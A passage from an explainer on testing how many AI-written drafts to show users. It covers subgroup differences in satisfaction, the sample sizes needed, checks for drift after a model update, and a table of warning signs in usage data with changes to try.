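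Average satisfaction can hide differences between kinds of users. Suppose that, as the number of drafts k rises from one to eight, fluent readers' satisfaction goes 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, while second-language readers' goes 4.0, 4.1, 3.8, 3.4. If the two groups are equally large, the averages are 4.0, 4.15, 4.1 and 4.0. A team that looked only at these averages would choose two drafts for everyone and miss that fluent readers do best with eight. To detect that an increase in k helps one half of users by 0.1 standard deviations more than the other half, a test needs about 6,280 people for each value of k, four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of that size.

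If a new model writes a better first draft, or eight drafts that are more alike, the old result may no longer hold. To detect this, a team can keep a tenth of new users on random values of k after the main test ends. With 10,000 new users a week, each of the four groups gains 250 users a week and reaches 1,570 in just over six weeks. Repeating the check on 50 requests can show much sooner that the drafts have changed.

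### Warning signs

A team can also check its ordinary usage data for signs that it offers too many options. Some users abandon or edit even a single draft, so the useful comparison is with users who see fewer drafts.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Users nearly always pick the first answer | They don't read the others, or the system's first choice really is best | Shuffle the order for a small share of users. If they still pick whatever comes first, shorten the drafts or show fewer. If they pick the system's favourite wherever it appears, show only that one, with others on request |
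| Users pick faster than they could read, such as within 10 seconds for four 150-word drafts, which take two and a half minutes | They are skimming, or clicking to get rid of the question | Put a one-line summary of the difference above each draft, and add a way to skip the choice |
| More users leave without an answer as k rises | The wait is too long, the choice is too hard, or the extra drafts are poor | Check loading times first, then reduce k or ask one question before writing |
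| Users edit heavily after picking | No draft fits, or they are combining parts of several | If they add facts, ask for those facts first. If they change the tone, make the drafts differ more in tone. If they paste from other drafts, make combining easier |
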